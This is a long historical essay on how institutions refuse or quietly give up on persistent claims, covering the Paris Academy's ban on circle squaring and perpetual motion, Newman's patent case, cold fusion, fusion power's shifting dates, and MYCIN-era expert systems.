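The failure of seventy years of criticism was a better reason, and the Academy's records support it. Refuting a single claim could take a lot of work. In 1751 an author named Clerget submitted a value of π equal to about 3.14159293. A circle is shorter than any polygon drawn around it, so Nicole calculated the perimeter of a surrounding polygon with 24,576 sides. For a circle of diameter 1, the perimeter was about 3.14159267, which is less than Clerget's value for the circle inside it. Clerget published a reply arguing that rounding had made Nicole's polygon too small, although Nicole had explained how he guarded against this, and complaining that Nicole was both judge and party to the dispute.

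Better-educated authors were no easier to persuade. Robert Basselin, a retired professor of philosophy at the University of Paris, met many times with Alexis Clairaut, one of the best mathematicians in Europe. Clairaut eventually found the mistake, which was that Basselin's argument needed four areas to increase by equal steps and only three of them did. Basselin rejected this and sent in another paper in 1742, but the Academy did not comment on it.

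Members disagreed about whether to keep reviewing such papers. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the mathematician who co-edited the *Encyclopédie*, was conscientious at first. Between 1742 and 1745 he wrote six reports on ten papers by a monk named Ancelot, all of which contained the same error. In 1746 he wrote on another author's paper that it was worthless, and in 1750 he took 87 days to write a four-line report. He became the leading advocate of a ban. Étienne Bézout, Alexandre Pingré and Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat thought, in the spirit of the Enlightenment, that instruction could bring the authors to reason. Jeaurat, an astronomer, handled nearly all the papers himself for more than ten years.

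Jacob thinks that without these teachers the ban could have come around 1750. It came in 1775 partly because Jeaurat took over the editing of an astronomical almanac that year and had less time. The Academy had also tried to reduce the work of reviewing by assigning a single examiner to most of these papers and leaving some letters unanswered. Nicole published tables of polygons so that authors could check their own values. In 1754 Jean-Étienne Montucla published a history of the problem, partly to discourage new attempts, but it was too difficult for its intended readers.

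The ban brought accusations of despotism. Vausenville, an inventor whose solution the Academy had rejected, sued it in 1779 for 150,000 livres from a prize that didn't exist. The journalist Simon Linguet compared the Academy to a synod that refuses to answer questions from its own clergy. But Jacob found no scholar who objected, and the academy in Lyon adopted the same policy in 1783. Papers still arrived from people who hadn't heard of the decision. The Academy was willing to consider a proof of impossibility, and in 1777 it examined a paper entitled "On the impossibility of squaring the circle". Jacob suggests that members hoped for a real proof, but their examiner found only "extravagances" about points and lines.

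### The overbalanced wheel

The minutes of 3 May 1775 record a decision about circle squaring only, although members had also discussed "some other similar" subjects. The version in the Academy's printed volume for that year adds doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and any machine presented as a perpetual motion. The Academy rejected such machines on the grounds that an effect cannot exceed its cause. It also pointed out that mechanics who could have done useful work had spent their fortunes on the search.

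Inventors had been drawing perpetual motion machines since the Middle Ages, and a favourite was the overbalanced wheel. Suppose 1-kilogram weights slide along the spokes, and the inventor wants each weight to be 100 cm from the axle on the way down and 60 cm on the way up. The descending weights would then always have the longer lever arm, so the inventor expects the wheel to turn by itself.

Over a full turn, each weight rises as far as it falls. On the way down it drops 200 cm, from 100 cm above the axle to 100 cm below it. At the bottom it moves inward, to 60 cm below the axle, which is a rise of 40 cm. It then climbs 120 cm on the other side. At the top it moves outward, from 60 cm above the axle to 100 cm above, which is another rise of 40 cm. The total rise is 40 + 120 + 40 = 200 cm, so lifting the weight takes exactly as much work as its fall supplies, and the net work over a full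 turn is zero. That net work equals the average turning force, or torque, multiplied by the angle turned, so the average torque is also zero, and friction brings the wheel to a stop.

If the inventor lets the weights slide by themselves, each one slides outward only after its spoke has dipped below the horizontal, and inward only after the spoke has risen above it. All the weights below the axle are then at the far ends of their spokes, on both sides of the wheel, and all the weights above it are near the centre, so the two sides balance.

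The calculation assumes that the work needed to lift a weight depends only on the height, whatever the path. Other machines use magnets, springs, water or heat, and each would need its own calculation. Physicists gradually began to use the failure of all these machines as a premise. In 1586 Simon Stevin derived the law of the inclined plane by assuming that a loop of chain hung over a wedge would not slide round forever. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, for example by letting falling weights drive paddles in water. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz assumed that nobody can continually get work from nothing, and developed this into a general law of conservation of energy.

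That law made the old failures much stronger evidence that perpetual motion is impossible. On their own, the failed machines showed only that those particular designs did not work. But the law also correctly predicts the results of experiments on heat, electricity and chemical reactions by people with no interest in perpetual motion, so anyone who claims an exception has to explain those results too. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that, for a very broad class of physical theories, energy is conserved if the laws do not change over time. This comes close to a proof that perpetual motion is impossible, but it still depends on an assumption about the world that only experiment can support.

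### Newman's machine at the Patent Office

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) still accepts applications for perpetual motion machines, but it may ask for a model. According to *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens* (2012), part of the USPTO's manual for examiners, the office does not ordinarily ask for a model to show that a device works, except in "cases involving perpetual motion". The legal ground is that a patent requires a useful invention, and USPTO guidance explains that a device is not useful if it does not produce the claimed results.

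IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011) tells inventors that they need a working prototype before the patent office will begin examination. The official wording is less strict, and the best-known case did not proceed this way. The demand does seem to deter inventors. The Los Angeles Times (1987), which summed it up as "First, show me," reported that it had reduced the number of applications.

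In 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". Batteries drove a large magnet, which turned beside or inside a huge coil of copper wire. Newman said the machine converted some of its own mass into energy. Examiners rejected the application based on the documents alone, and in 1982 the patent office's appeal board agreed with them. The board reasoned that if more energy came out than went in, some of the output could be fed back and the machine would run forever, which is impossible.

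Newman sued, and the first review of the evidence went in his favor. The judge referred the case to a special master, an outside expert who had once headed the Patent Office. Newman had test reports from universities and elsewhere, while the government had an expert's opinion that the result was impossible. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the master called Newman's evidence "overwhelming," found no factual evidence against it, and concluded that Newman was entitled to a patent if he met the law's other requirements.

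The judge did not accept this and sent the application to a second examiner, who demanded working models. Newman declined to supply any. The court then ordered him to hand over one machine to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He challenged the terms in the appeal court, which, according to the law review note *In re Newman*, ruled out orders that would have let the government dismantle or destroy the machine.

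The tests ran from March to June 1986. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes how the laboratory used two different wattmeters to measure the power drawn from a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries. It also used more than one method to measure the output, taken as the power delivered to resistors connected across the coil. The machine worked best when the strips of adhesive tape on its rotating switch were fresh, so the team replaced them often. After correction for known errors, the output power was between 27% and 67% of the input. The courts quoted the uncorrected upper figure of 77%.

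At the trial Newman's main witness, the physicist Roger Hastings, argued that the laboratory had ignored the machine's most important output, bursts of high-frequency current, or "back spikes", that might be recharging its batteries. The laboratory had filtered these out because they interfered with its instruments, but Hebner and colleagues had measured the high-frequency power separately. It was less than 3% of the rest, and the overall flow of power was from the batteries to the machine. They did not test how long the batteries lasted, which was the effect Newman's witnesses said they had seen.

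*Newman v. Quigg* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1988) gives Newman's own conduct as a further reason to believe the tests. He wouldn't tell the laboratory where to measure the output, and he didn't object to the test plan. He had insisted on the right to have observers present, but none came in three months. The judge inferred that Newman had expected to fail and ruled against him. The appeals court agreed in July 1989, nearly nine years after the application.

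The Patent Office was right from the beginning, but it couldn't defend its decision until somebody had measured the machine. Measuring that one machine took a specialist laboratory three months, which explains why the office puts the burden on the inventor to build and demonstrate one.

### A jury chosen by the claimant

Clerget had complained that his examiner was both judge and party. The Irish company Steorn tried an arrangement that avoided this complaint. In August 2006 it placed an advertisement in *The Economist* inviting scientists to test a technology that it said used magnets to produce free energy. It chose a jury of 22 from the applicants. In June 2009 the jurors announced unanimously that Steorn's attempts had not shown the production of energy, and they stopped work.

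Steorn blamed the delay on technical problems, which it said it had now solved. It held more public demonstrations and stayed in business until 2016. The company had picked its own judges but had never committed to any particular response if they found against it. The verdict gave outsiders a good reason to stop paying attention, roughly as the Academy's decision had in 1775.

### Cold fusion

Cold fusion was a more respectable claim, made by established scientists, and it did not contradict the conservation of energy. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell on a laboratory bench. Conventional fusion experiments heat their fuel to around a hundred million degrees. Fleischmann and Pons had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium,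 a heavier form of hydrogen that palladium absorbs in large amounts. They said the cell gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain.

Physicists immediately asked about neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, and each fusion yields about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average. One watt of heat therefore takes about 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second, which should release more than 800 billion neutrons a second, a lethal dose for anyone working next to the cell. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 a second, roughly one twenty-millionth of what even one watt would require. Supporters have since proposed that nuclei fuse differently inside palladium, without releasing neutrons, but no accepted theory explains how.

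Within weeks, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim a few days later because its detector was responding to heat. Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech found neither excess heat nor radiation, and pointed out that an unstirred cell can give misleading temperature readings. Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory where Fleischmann was a consultant, ran many cells and found nothing. A few groups reported excess heat or tritium, another product of fusion, but could not produce either reliably.

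In November 1989, a US Department of Energy panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy or of a new nuclear process. It advised against special funding or dedicated research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments through the usual channels. One of its chairmen, the physicist Norman Ramsey, insisted on a preamble about why the question was hard to close. Even supporters agreed that the effect appeared only sometimes, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any careful experiment that found nothing as one of the times when it hadn't appeared. Lakatos described this difficulty, in which an auxiliary hypothesis can be used to explain away every failure.

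Much of the scientific community behaved as if the panel had recommended a ban, although it had not. Leading journals published very little on cold fusion, and most physicists and chemists avoided it. The Patent Office rejected applications on the same ground it had used against Newman, and in 2000 an appeals court upheld one of these rejections.

In 2004 the Department of Energy agreed to review cold fusion again at the request of several researchers. Eighteen reviewers read a summary of the evidence, and half of them also attended a day of presentations. They split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling. About two thirds were unconvinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, and only one was fully convinced. The department concluded that little had changed since 1989. Nearly all the reviewers thought, as the 1989 reviewers had, that funders should consider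 good individual proposals.

Google paid for a more thorough attempt, spending about $10 million from 2015 on a program of some 30 researchers, led by Curtis Berlinguette and others, who suspected that scientists had stopped investigating cold fusion too early. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. In one set of experiments, they heated 420 samples of metal powder with hydrogen, and none produced excess heat. The results make it much harder to argue that nobody competent has looked, but they don't rule out every version of the claim, because the team had trouble getting as much deuterium into palladium as supporters consider necessary, and keeping it there.

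In 2023 an agency of the Department of Energy selected eight projects to share another $10 million, hoping to break the stalemate. In August 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that loading more deuterium into a palladium target raised its fusion rate by about 15%, which they confirmed by counting neutrons. They fired deuterium ions at one side of the target, which causes some fusion by a well-understood process, and used electrolysis to load the additional deuterium from the other side. The apparatus used about 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion. The experiment tested something different from the 1989 claim and does not support it, but it shows there was worthwhile research to do on deuterium in palladium, which most scientists had avoided for decades.

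### When the excluded claim is right

The Paris Academy once rejected a true claim that sounded absurd. A few years before the 1775 decision, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined a stone that villagers said had fallen from the sky at Lucé in 1768. They concluded that it was an ordinary earthly stone, probably struck by lightning. In 1803 thousands of stones fell around the town of L'Aigle, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there to collect specimens and question witnesses. His report persuaded most French scientists that such stones do fall from the sky. If the Academy had formally refused to consider falling stones, and its successor had kept the rule, Biot would have found it harder to get his evidence considered.

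Patent examiners have had to change their minds too. In 1969 a US court upheld the rejection of a patent on a method for restoring hair growth, a kind of claim officials found hard to believe. Doctors then noticed that minoxidil, a drug for high blood pressure, made patients grow hair. In 1999 an appeal court cited existing patents on baldness treatments when it overturned the rejection of another such patent. The earlier scepticism did limited damage because the decisive evidence came from medicine and did not depend on examiners being open-minded.

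A refusal is more harmful when every institution adopts it, as nearly happened with cold fusion. Careful researchers then leave the subject, because working on it could damage their careers. The people who stay are mostly those who were already convinced, and outsiders have less reason to trust their results. The lack of good evidence then seems to justify the refusal that helped cause it. Jacob wonders whether the old ban on circle squaring had a similar effect on Charles Hermite, who proved in 1873 that the number e is transcendental but declined to attempt the same proof for π. Hermite may simply have thought it too hard.

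An institution that refuses to review claims can limit the damage by specifying evidence that would make it look again, as long as someone with a true claim could realistically provide it. Perpetual motion suits this approach because a machine that produced more energy than it used could power itself, so its inventor could disconnect the batteries and let the examiner watch it run. A cold fusion researcher has no equally simple demonstration while the reported effect is small and comes and goes. That is a reason to keep a modest amount of money available for good experiments, as both Energy Department reviews advised.

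## Concession by budget: fusion power and its moving dates

Supporters of cold fusion had to persuade physicists that their effect existed, whereas hot fusion is known to power the Sun and hydrogen bombs. The open question since the 1950s has been whether anyone can build a machine that turns it into affordable electricity, and when. Governments have cancelled fusion machines, one of them on the day of its dedication, and researchers have missed one target date after another, but the field as a whole has never given up the goal.

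### Three kinds of gain

Most designs fuse deuterium with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be a *plasma*, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. A fifth of the energy from each fusion goes to a helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma and heats it. The rest leaves with a neutron.

The *gain*, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power the machine delivers to the plasma. The two are equal at Q = 1, called *breakeven*. At Q = 5, the helium nuclei heat the plasma as strongly as the machine does. The plasma reaches *ignition* when the helium nuclei can keep it hot by themselves, so the operators can turn the heaters off.

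In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a plasma must hold its heat. Suppose each cubic metre contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons, all at temperature T, measured in units of energy. The plasma then holds energy 3nT. If τ is the time it would take to lose that much at the current rate, it loses 3nT/τ every second. The number of fusions per second is (n²/4)R, where R is a measured reaction rate that depends on temperature. If each fusion leaves energy E in the plasma, ignition requires (n²/4)RE to be at least 3nT/τ, which rearranges to

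nτ ≥ 12T/(RE).

This is a form of the *Lawson criterion*. At about 170 million degrees the right-hand side is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre, or somewhat more if radiation losses are included. Magnets can hold a plasma of about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, so the plasma must keep its heat for about two seconds. Lasers can compress a fuel pellet so hard that a ten-billionth of a second is enough.

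Getting more energy out of the fuel than goes into it is much easier than getting net electricity from a whole power plant. Suppose a plant with a Q of 10 puts 50 megawatts into its plasma and gets 500 megawatts of fusion power. If it converts 40% of the combined 550 megawatts of heat into electricity, it generates 220 megawatts. Heaters that are 40% efficient use 125 megawatts of that, and pumps and refrigeration for the magnets could use much of the remaining 95.

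A fusion plant that produces surplus electricity may still cost too much to compete. Neutrons from the fusion reaction damage the machine around the plasma. Tritium barely exists in nature and has a half-life of 12 years, so a plant would have to make its own. In Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calls this one of several burdens that the industry has not yet seriously addressed.

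### ZETA's neutrons

In January 1958 the British laboratory at Harwell announced promising results from ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that squeezed deuterium with the magnetic field of a current flowing through the gas. ZETA gave off neutrons at about the rate physicists expected from a plasma at five million degrees. The laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in a hot plasma, and newspapers wrote about the prospect of unlimited energy from seawater.

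The neutrons' energy could show whether heat had caused the fusion. In a uniformly hot plasma, nuclei collide from every direction, so the neutrons have the same average energy whichever way they leave. If electric fields instead drive a few nuclei round the ring into slower ones, the neutrons that leave in the direction of travel have more energy. Basil Rose, a Harwell physicist, measured the neutrons' energy along the ring, then reversed the current and measured again. The energy changed, which meant that electric fields had driven the nuclei. This was still fusion, but it used far more energy than it could return. Harwell withdrew its claim in May, less than four months after announcing it.

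Harwell withdrew its claim but ran the machine for another ten years. Later in 1958 the United States and Britain ended secrecy in their fusion research. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, Richard Post, who led the laboratory's fusion group, recalled that people had recognised the problem "would be long and difficult". Openness helped the field choose between designs. In 1969 British physicists took a laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed that the Soviet *tokamak* was as hot as its builders had reported. A tokamak is also ring-shaped, but it has strong external magnets as well as a current in the plasma. Other countries soon began building tokamaks.

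### How far away is fusion?

According to an old joke, fusion is always thirty years away. In 2023 three researchers tested this against 45 documents, published between 1985 and 2022, that estimated how long fusion would take. They searched academic databases and Google Scholar for phrases such as "years away" and followed up references. The sample includes scientific papers, journalism and official reports. When a document gave a range, they used the midpoint, and when it quoted somebody else's forecast, they counted that forecast as the view of the document's author. They acknowledge that their search was not systematic and may have missed relevant documents.

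They fitted a curve to the forecasts for the first fusion electricity. The dates in the last column are the curve's values added to the approximate years when people made the forecasts.

| Forecast made | Years to first power | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

The researchers concluded that the joke is technically wrong and that progress is accelerating. They also fitted straight lines, with slopes of −0.43 years per year for first power and −0.25 for the first commercial plant. Their prose appears to swap the two, since they write that first power got closer by 2.5 years a decade and commercial power by 4.3. Neither figure is very encouraging, because the wait would have shortened by ten years every decade if people had kept forecasting the same date. Even at the faster rate of 4.3, the expected date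 moved almost six years later each decade.

The last two rows are better news because the expected date stopped moving. But this finding depends on the end of a curve fitted to few documents, from years when companies were raising money by promising early dates. Forecasts can also get shorter because forecasters have become more optimistic, with or without good reason.

### Dates with a price attached

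The usual defence of the missed dates is that governments never provided the money needed to meet them. In 1976 US officials published a plan for magnetic fusion that tied the date to the budget. On the most expensive of its five schedules, a demonstration power plant would run by 1990. Three slower, cheaper schedules put the date at 1993, 1998 and 2005. On the fifth, which kept funding roughly level, the planners thought a practical plant might never be built.

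Congress seemed at first to choose one of the faster schedules. A 1980 law called for larger budgets and for construction of a demonstration plant to begin in the early 1990s, but the government never carried it out, and funding eventually fell below even the level at which the planners had promised nothing. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) gives the budget for magnetic fusion as more than $300 million a year by 1980, about $450 million at its peak around 1984, and $240 million in 1997. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1980 and 1997, so the 1997 budget bought only about 40% of what $300 million had bought in 1980.

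Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, argues that the program stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough, "not because the physics was impossible". He directs a fusion research center and wants more funding, but the budget figures support his claim that investment was too low. They can't show that the planners' dates were realistic, because the program never received the funding those dates assumed.

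The machines that were funded are a fairer test. After the oil crisis of 1973, officials asked the fusion laboratories what they could deliver and when. At a meeting between Christmas and New Year 1974, the officials asked for a machine that would show fusion's potential for no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge's design for an ignition machine would have cost far more. Princeton unexpectedly proposed a cheaper design that aimed only at breakeven, which became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. It eventually cost more than $300 million, partly because of high inflation.

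In 1994 the reactor produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 0.27. A larger European tokamak, JET, reached 0.67 in 1997. Researchers had found in the early 1980s that turbulence carries heat out of a tokamak faster as the heating power rises. Larger tokamaks hold heat longer, so with more money the program might have overcome this problem sooner. But the planners of 1976 did not know how large a machine they needed, so they could not have reliably estimated the cost of a power plant. Lack of funding explains much of the delay, but it doesn't explain why a reactor that was funded and built to break even produced only about a quarter as much power as was used to heat it.

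### What moved the budgets

Conn, an engineer who sat on several of the official review panels, thinks scientific results had little effect on fusion budgets. He writes that scientific achievements "have never been sufficient" to bring about a large and lasting rise. In his account, every large rise or fall in US funding since 1970 followed an outside event. The oil crisis raised the magnetic fusion budget about tenfold in the 1970s. Oil prices then collapsed in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration believed industry should pay for demonstration plants. In 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their first summit to cooperate on fusion, which protected the budget for several years. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994 and set out to balance the federal budget, magnetic fusion lost a third of its funding in two years.

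His own history shows that results mattered more when the program chose between designs. The program turned down a large *theta pinch*, which squeezes plasma with a sudden magnetic pulse, because the experiments were discouraging, and it closed that line of research. It also dropped another magnetic design, the Elmo Bumpy Torus, shortly after 1980. Researchers gave up carbon dioxide lasers for compressing fuel pellets after learning that pellets absorb shorter wavelengths much better. These ordinary technical concessions attracted little attention because each left other routes to fusion open.

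So politics largely set the size of the budget, while results helped decide who got it. Conn advised his colleagues to keep a balanced program and a design ready for the next crisis. This was sensible for people who depended on Congress, but it made the budget a poor guide to whether fusion was working.

### The machine that never ran

Livermore's main alternative to the tokamak was the *magnetic mirror*, a straight tube of plasma with a stronger magnetic field at each end. A charged particle spirals along the field, and as the field strengthens, the particle circles faster and moves forward more slowly until it turns back. Particles moving almost straight along the field still escape, and collisions keep deflecting others onto the same path. In the 1970s physicists proposed the tandem mirror, which adds a small mirror at each end. The plasma in these end mirrors builds up a positive voltage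 that pushes escaping nuclei back.

Livermore began building its Mirror Fusion Test Facility in 1977. After encouraging results from a smaller tandem mirror, it redesigned the facility as a tandem mirror too. The resulting machine had a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and a final cost of $372 million. Some doubted that the evidence justified so large a step. According to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*, the Energy Department official Edwin Kintner later said he had wanted the "tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". The project's director, T. Kenneth Fowler, described building big machines as "a mixture of lead times, resources, prudence and gambling".

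About 300 people attended the dedication on 21 February 1986. The Secretary of Energy, John Herrington, sent a letter congratulating the team and regretting that "budget pressures dictate that we must put it into standby". The department shut the machine down that day, before it had held any plasma. Livermore salvaged parts for other projects and scrapped the rest in 1998.

Herrington blamed the deficit, and Livermore's own history cites declining budgets and fading interest in new energy sources. Conn agrees that the program could not afford to run both the mirror machine and the Princeton tokamak, but he adds that tokamaks were producing strong results while the existing tandem mirrors were falling short of expectations. Those results made it easy to choose the tokamak when the budget could not cover both.

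Nobody knows whether the machine would have worked. A group at the University of Wisconsin has since returned to the mirror design with much stronger superconducting magnets and made its first plasma in 2024, so the concession may yet prove mistaken. The concession also left tokamak researchers with less competition. In the early 1990s the program cancelled the largest remaining American alternative to the tokamak, a machine under construction at Los Alamos. Critics could then argue that the program had settled on one design too early, and Conn thinks this left it more exposed to the cuts of the mid-1990s.

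### The laser that missed its deadline

The National Ignition Facility, also at Livermore, had both a deadline and most of the money it needed. Its 192 lasers heat a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays that compress a pellet of fuel inside it. The facility's researchers define ignition as getting more energy from fusion than the lasers deliver.

Livermore had been asking for such a laser since the mid-1980s, without success. Conn recounts that nuclear weapons designers preferred to spend the money on underground tests. In 1992 the United States stopped testing. The designers needed another way to study their weapons and began to support the laser, which Livermore finished in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion.

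The program had promised ignition by the end of September 2012. By then its best shots had released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from about 1.7 million joules of laser light. Computer models had predicted far more, but the pellets collapsed unevenly, and material from their shells mixed into the fuel and cooled it. In 2016 an official review concluded that ignition was unlikely within two years and uncertain within five, and questioned whether this laser could ever achieve it.

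A funder interested only in electricity could reasonably have stopped there. But the facility stayed open because it was still useful for weapons research, and its researchers kept improving the pellets and the laser pulses. Yields reached about 50,000 joules by 2018 and 1.35 million in August 2021. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 million joules from 2.05 million joules of laser light. In April 2025, another released 8.6 million joules from 2.08 million, a gain of just over 4.

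The lasers draw roughly 300 million joules of electricity per shot, about 35 times the 2025 yield, so the facility is still very far from producing more energy than it uses. The 2016 reviewers were right to doubt that it would reach the narrower goal, given what they knew, but closing the facility would have been a mistaken concession. Physics caused far more of the delay than a shortage of money did, and a weapons budget paid for the extra ten years.

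### ITER and the private companies

The 1985 summit led to ITER, a tokamak in southern France designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity. When its members agreed to build it in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule that the project presented in 2024, research operations begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. The pandemic caused some of the delay, as did repairs to misshapen sections of the vessel and cracked cooling pipes. The immediate causes were faults in manufacturing and coordination, though a larger budget might have paid for more spare parts and inspections.

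Commonwealth Fusion Systems, spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building SPARC, a much smaller tokamak whose advantage is stronger magnets. The pressure a tokamak can hold rises with the square of the magnetic field, and at a given temperature fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field can give up to sixteen times the power from the same volume. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company has raised $4 billion in total, expects SPARC to reach a gain above 10, and plans to supply electricity from a first power plant in the early 2030s.

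In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to have SPARC ready by 2025. By February 2026 it was aiming for 2027 (Blum, 2026, *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*). That August its chief executive said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

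The date has slipped, but outsiders have had other results to judge the company by. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says that physicists who reviewed the early design doubted only the magnets. The company therefore built a large prototype magnet first. It worked in 2021, and a $1.8 billion funding round followed. The company has since tested 13 of the production magnets. It will next try to produce a first plasma and then to pass breakeven. If SPARC holds heat much less well than the models predict, these tests will show it before anyone finishes a power plant.

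Helion, a company in Washington State, has promised electricity sooner than its competitors. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and compress them with magnets. As the merged plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, with no need for steam or turbines. The company has revised its goals several times:

- In 2015 its chief executive expected a net energy gain within three years. Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028* reports that in 2023 a representative would not say whether Helion had achieved it, but explained that the early timelines had assumed faster fundraising.
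- In 2021 the company expected its next prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It has published no results showing this. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* now gives the goal as "to demonstrate electricity from fusion", on the grounds that "net" was unclear and did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose.
- In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts from a plant called Orion. As late as July 2025, Helion (2025) described itself as on track to deliver electricity by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now has only "initial operations" beginning that year.

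*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) quotes an executive saying that "in no universe" will Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The contract, as Scientific American describes it, already allowed until the following year for full power. Helion made a bigger change when it dropped the word "net" from its goal of demonstrating net electricity from fusion. Polaris can store 50 million joules for each pulse, and Helion claims it can recover more than 95% of its electricity. At 95%, a full pulse loses 2.5 million joules. Fusion would have to replace all of that loss before the machine had any net electricity, but only a measurable fraction of it to demonstrate electricity from fusion.

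Polaris has achieved fusion with tritium and reached 150 million degrees. But John Slough, whose research led to Helion and who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that colliding the rings so fast makes them unstable and destroys their confinement. Helion replies that his models are dated and that its pulses end before most instabilities can grow. The company publishes very little data on how its plasmas perform, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

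### What a missed date can show

When a fusion date passes without a power plant, researchers can blame the budget and critics the physics, because the missed date is consistent with both. We can tell which explanation is right only if somebody wrote down beforehand how much money the date assumed. If the funder then provides that amount and the project still misses the date, the technical plan was wrong. Helion stated its fundraising assumption only after the three years were over, when nobody outside the company could check whether it had been part of the forecast.

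The planners of 1976 did state their condition in advance, but it did not help anyone judge the physics because Congress never provided the money. An intermediate test can work even on a reduced budget, because a machine that costs a tenth as much as a power plant can still be used to check predictions of how long it will hold its heat. At the National Ignition Facility, the yields of 2012 showed that the computer models were badly wrong, and the rising yields after that gave its supporters a better argument than asking for patience. The US government now runs a program that pays fusion companies only when they reach agreed technical targets.

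Such a test is useful only if its definition stays fixed. Helion has a reason to take the date seriously, because its contract with Microsoft carries financial penalties. But according to the executive, the contract requires only that Orion be connected to the grid and have begun operating by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not determine whether that includes supplying any electricity.

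## Concession without announcement: expert systems

In the 1980s AI researchers made ambitious promises about *expert systems*, programs that reason from rules obtained from human specialists. The promises were as ambitious as the fusion researchers' promise of a power plant, but most AI researchers stopped making them within about ten years, while fusion researchers still make theirs. Companies closed or changed their products, governments moved their money, and researchers renamed their work, but no proof or official panel marks the point where they gave up.

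### How MYCIN reasoned

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge is a list of rules, each stating what to conclude if certain things are true. The program, or *inference engine*, decides which rules to apply and when. In principle, someone could replace rules about infections with rules about engine faults without changing the inference engine.

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives one of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*.

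MYCIN's inference engine worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It collected every rule relevant to that goal. If one of those rules depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal with its own set of rules. MYCIN prompted the doctor for a fact only when its rules could not supply it. The doctor could reply "WHY" to any prompt, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

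The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Certainty factors were needed because the doctors who supplied the rules said that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a diagnosis, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the remaining gap to full certainty. Suppose the rule above supports *Bacteroides* with certainty 0.6 and another rule supports it with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4, and the second closes half of it:

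0.6 + 0.5(1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

Applying the rules in the other order gives the same total. A rule counts for less when the doctor is unsure of a fact it depends on. If the doctor is only 0.7 certain that the organism grows without oxygen, the first rule contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the total falls to about 0.71.

The formula treats every rule as new evidence, so weak rules add up quickly. Ten rules with a certainty of 0.2 each produce a combined certainty of 0.89, even if several restate the same observation. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. The developers had noticed several such weaknesses by 1976 but left most alone because the program's advice was good.

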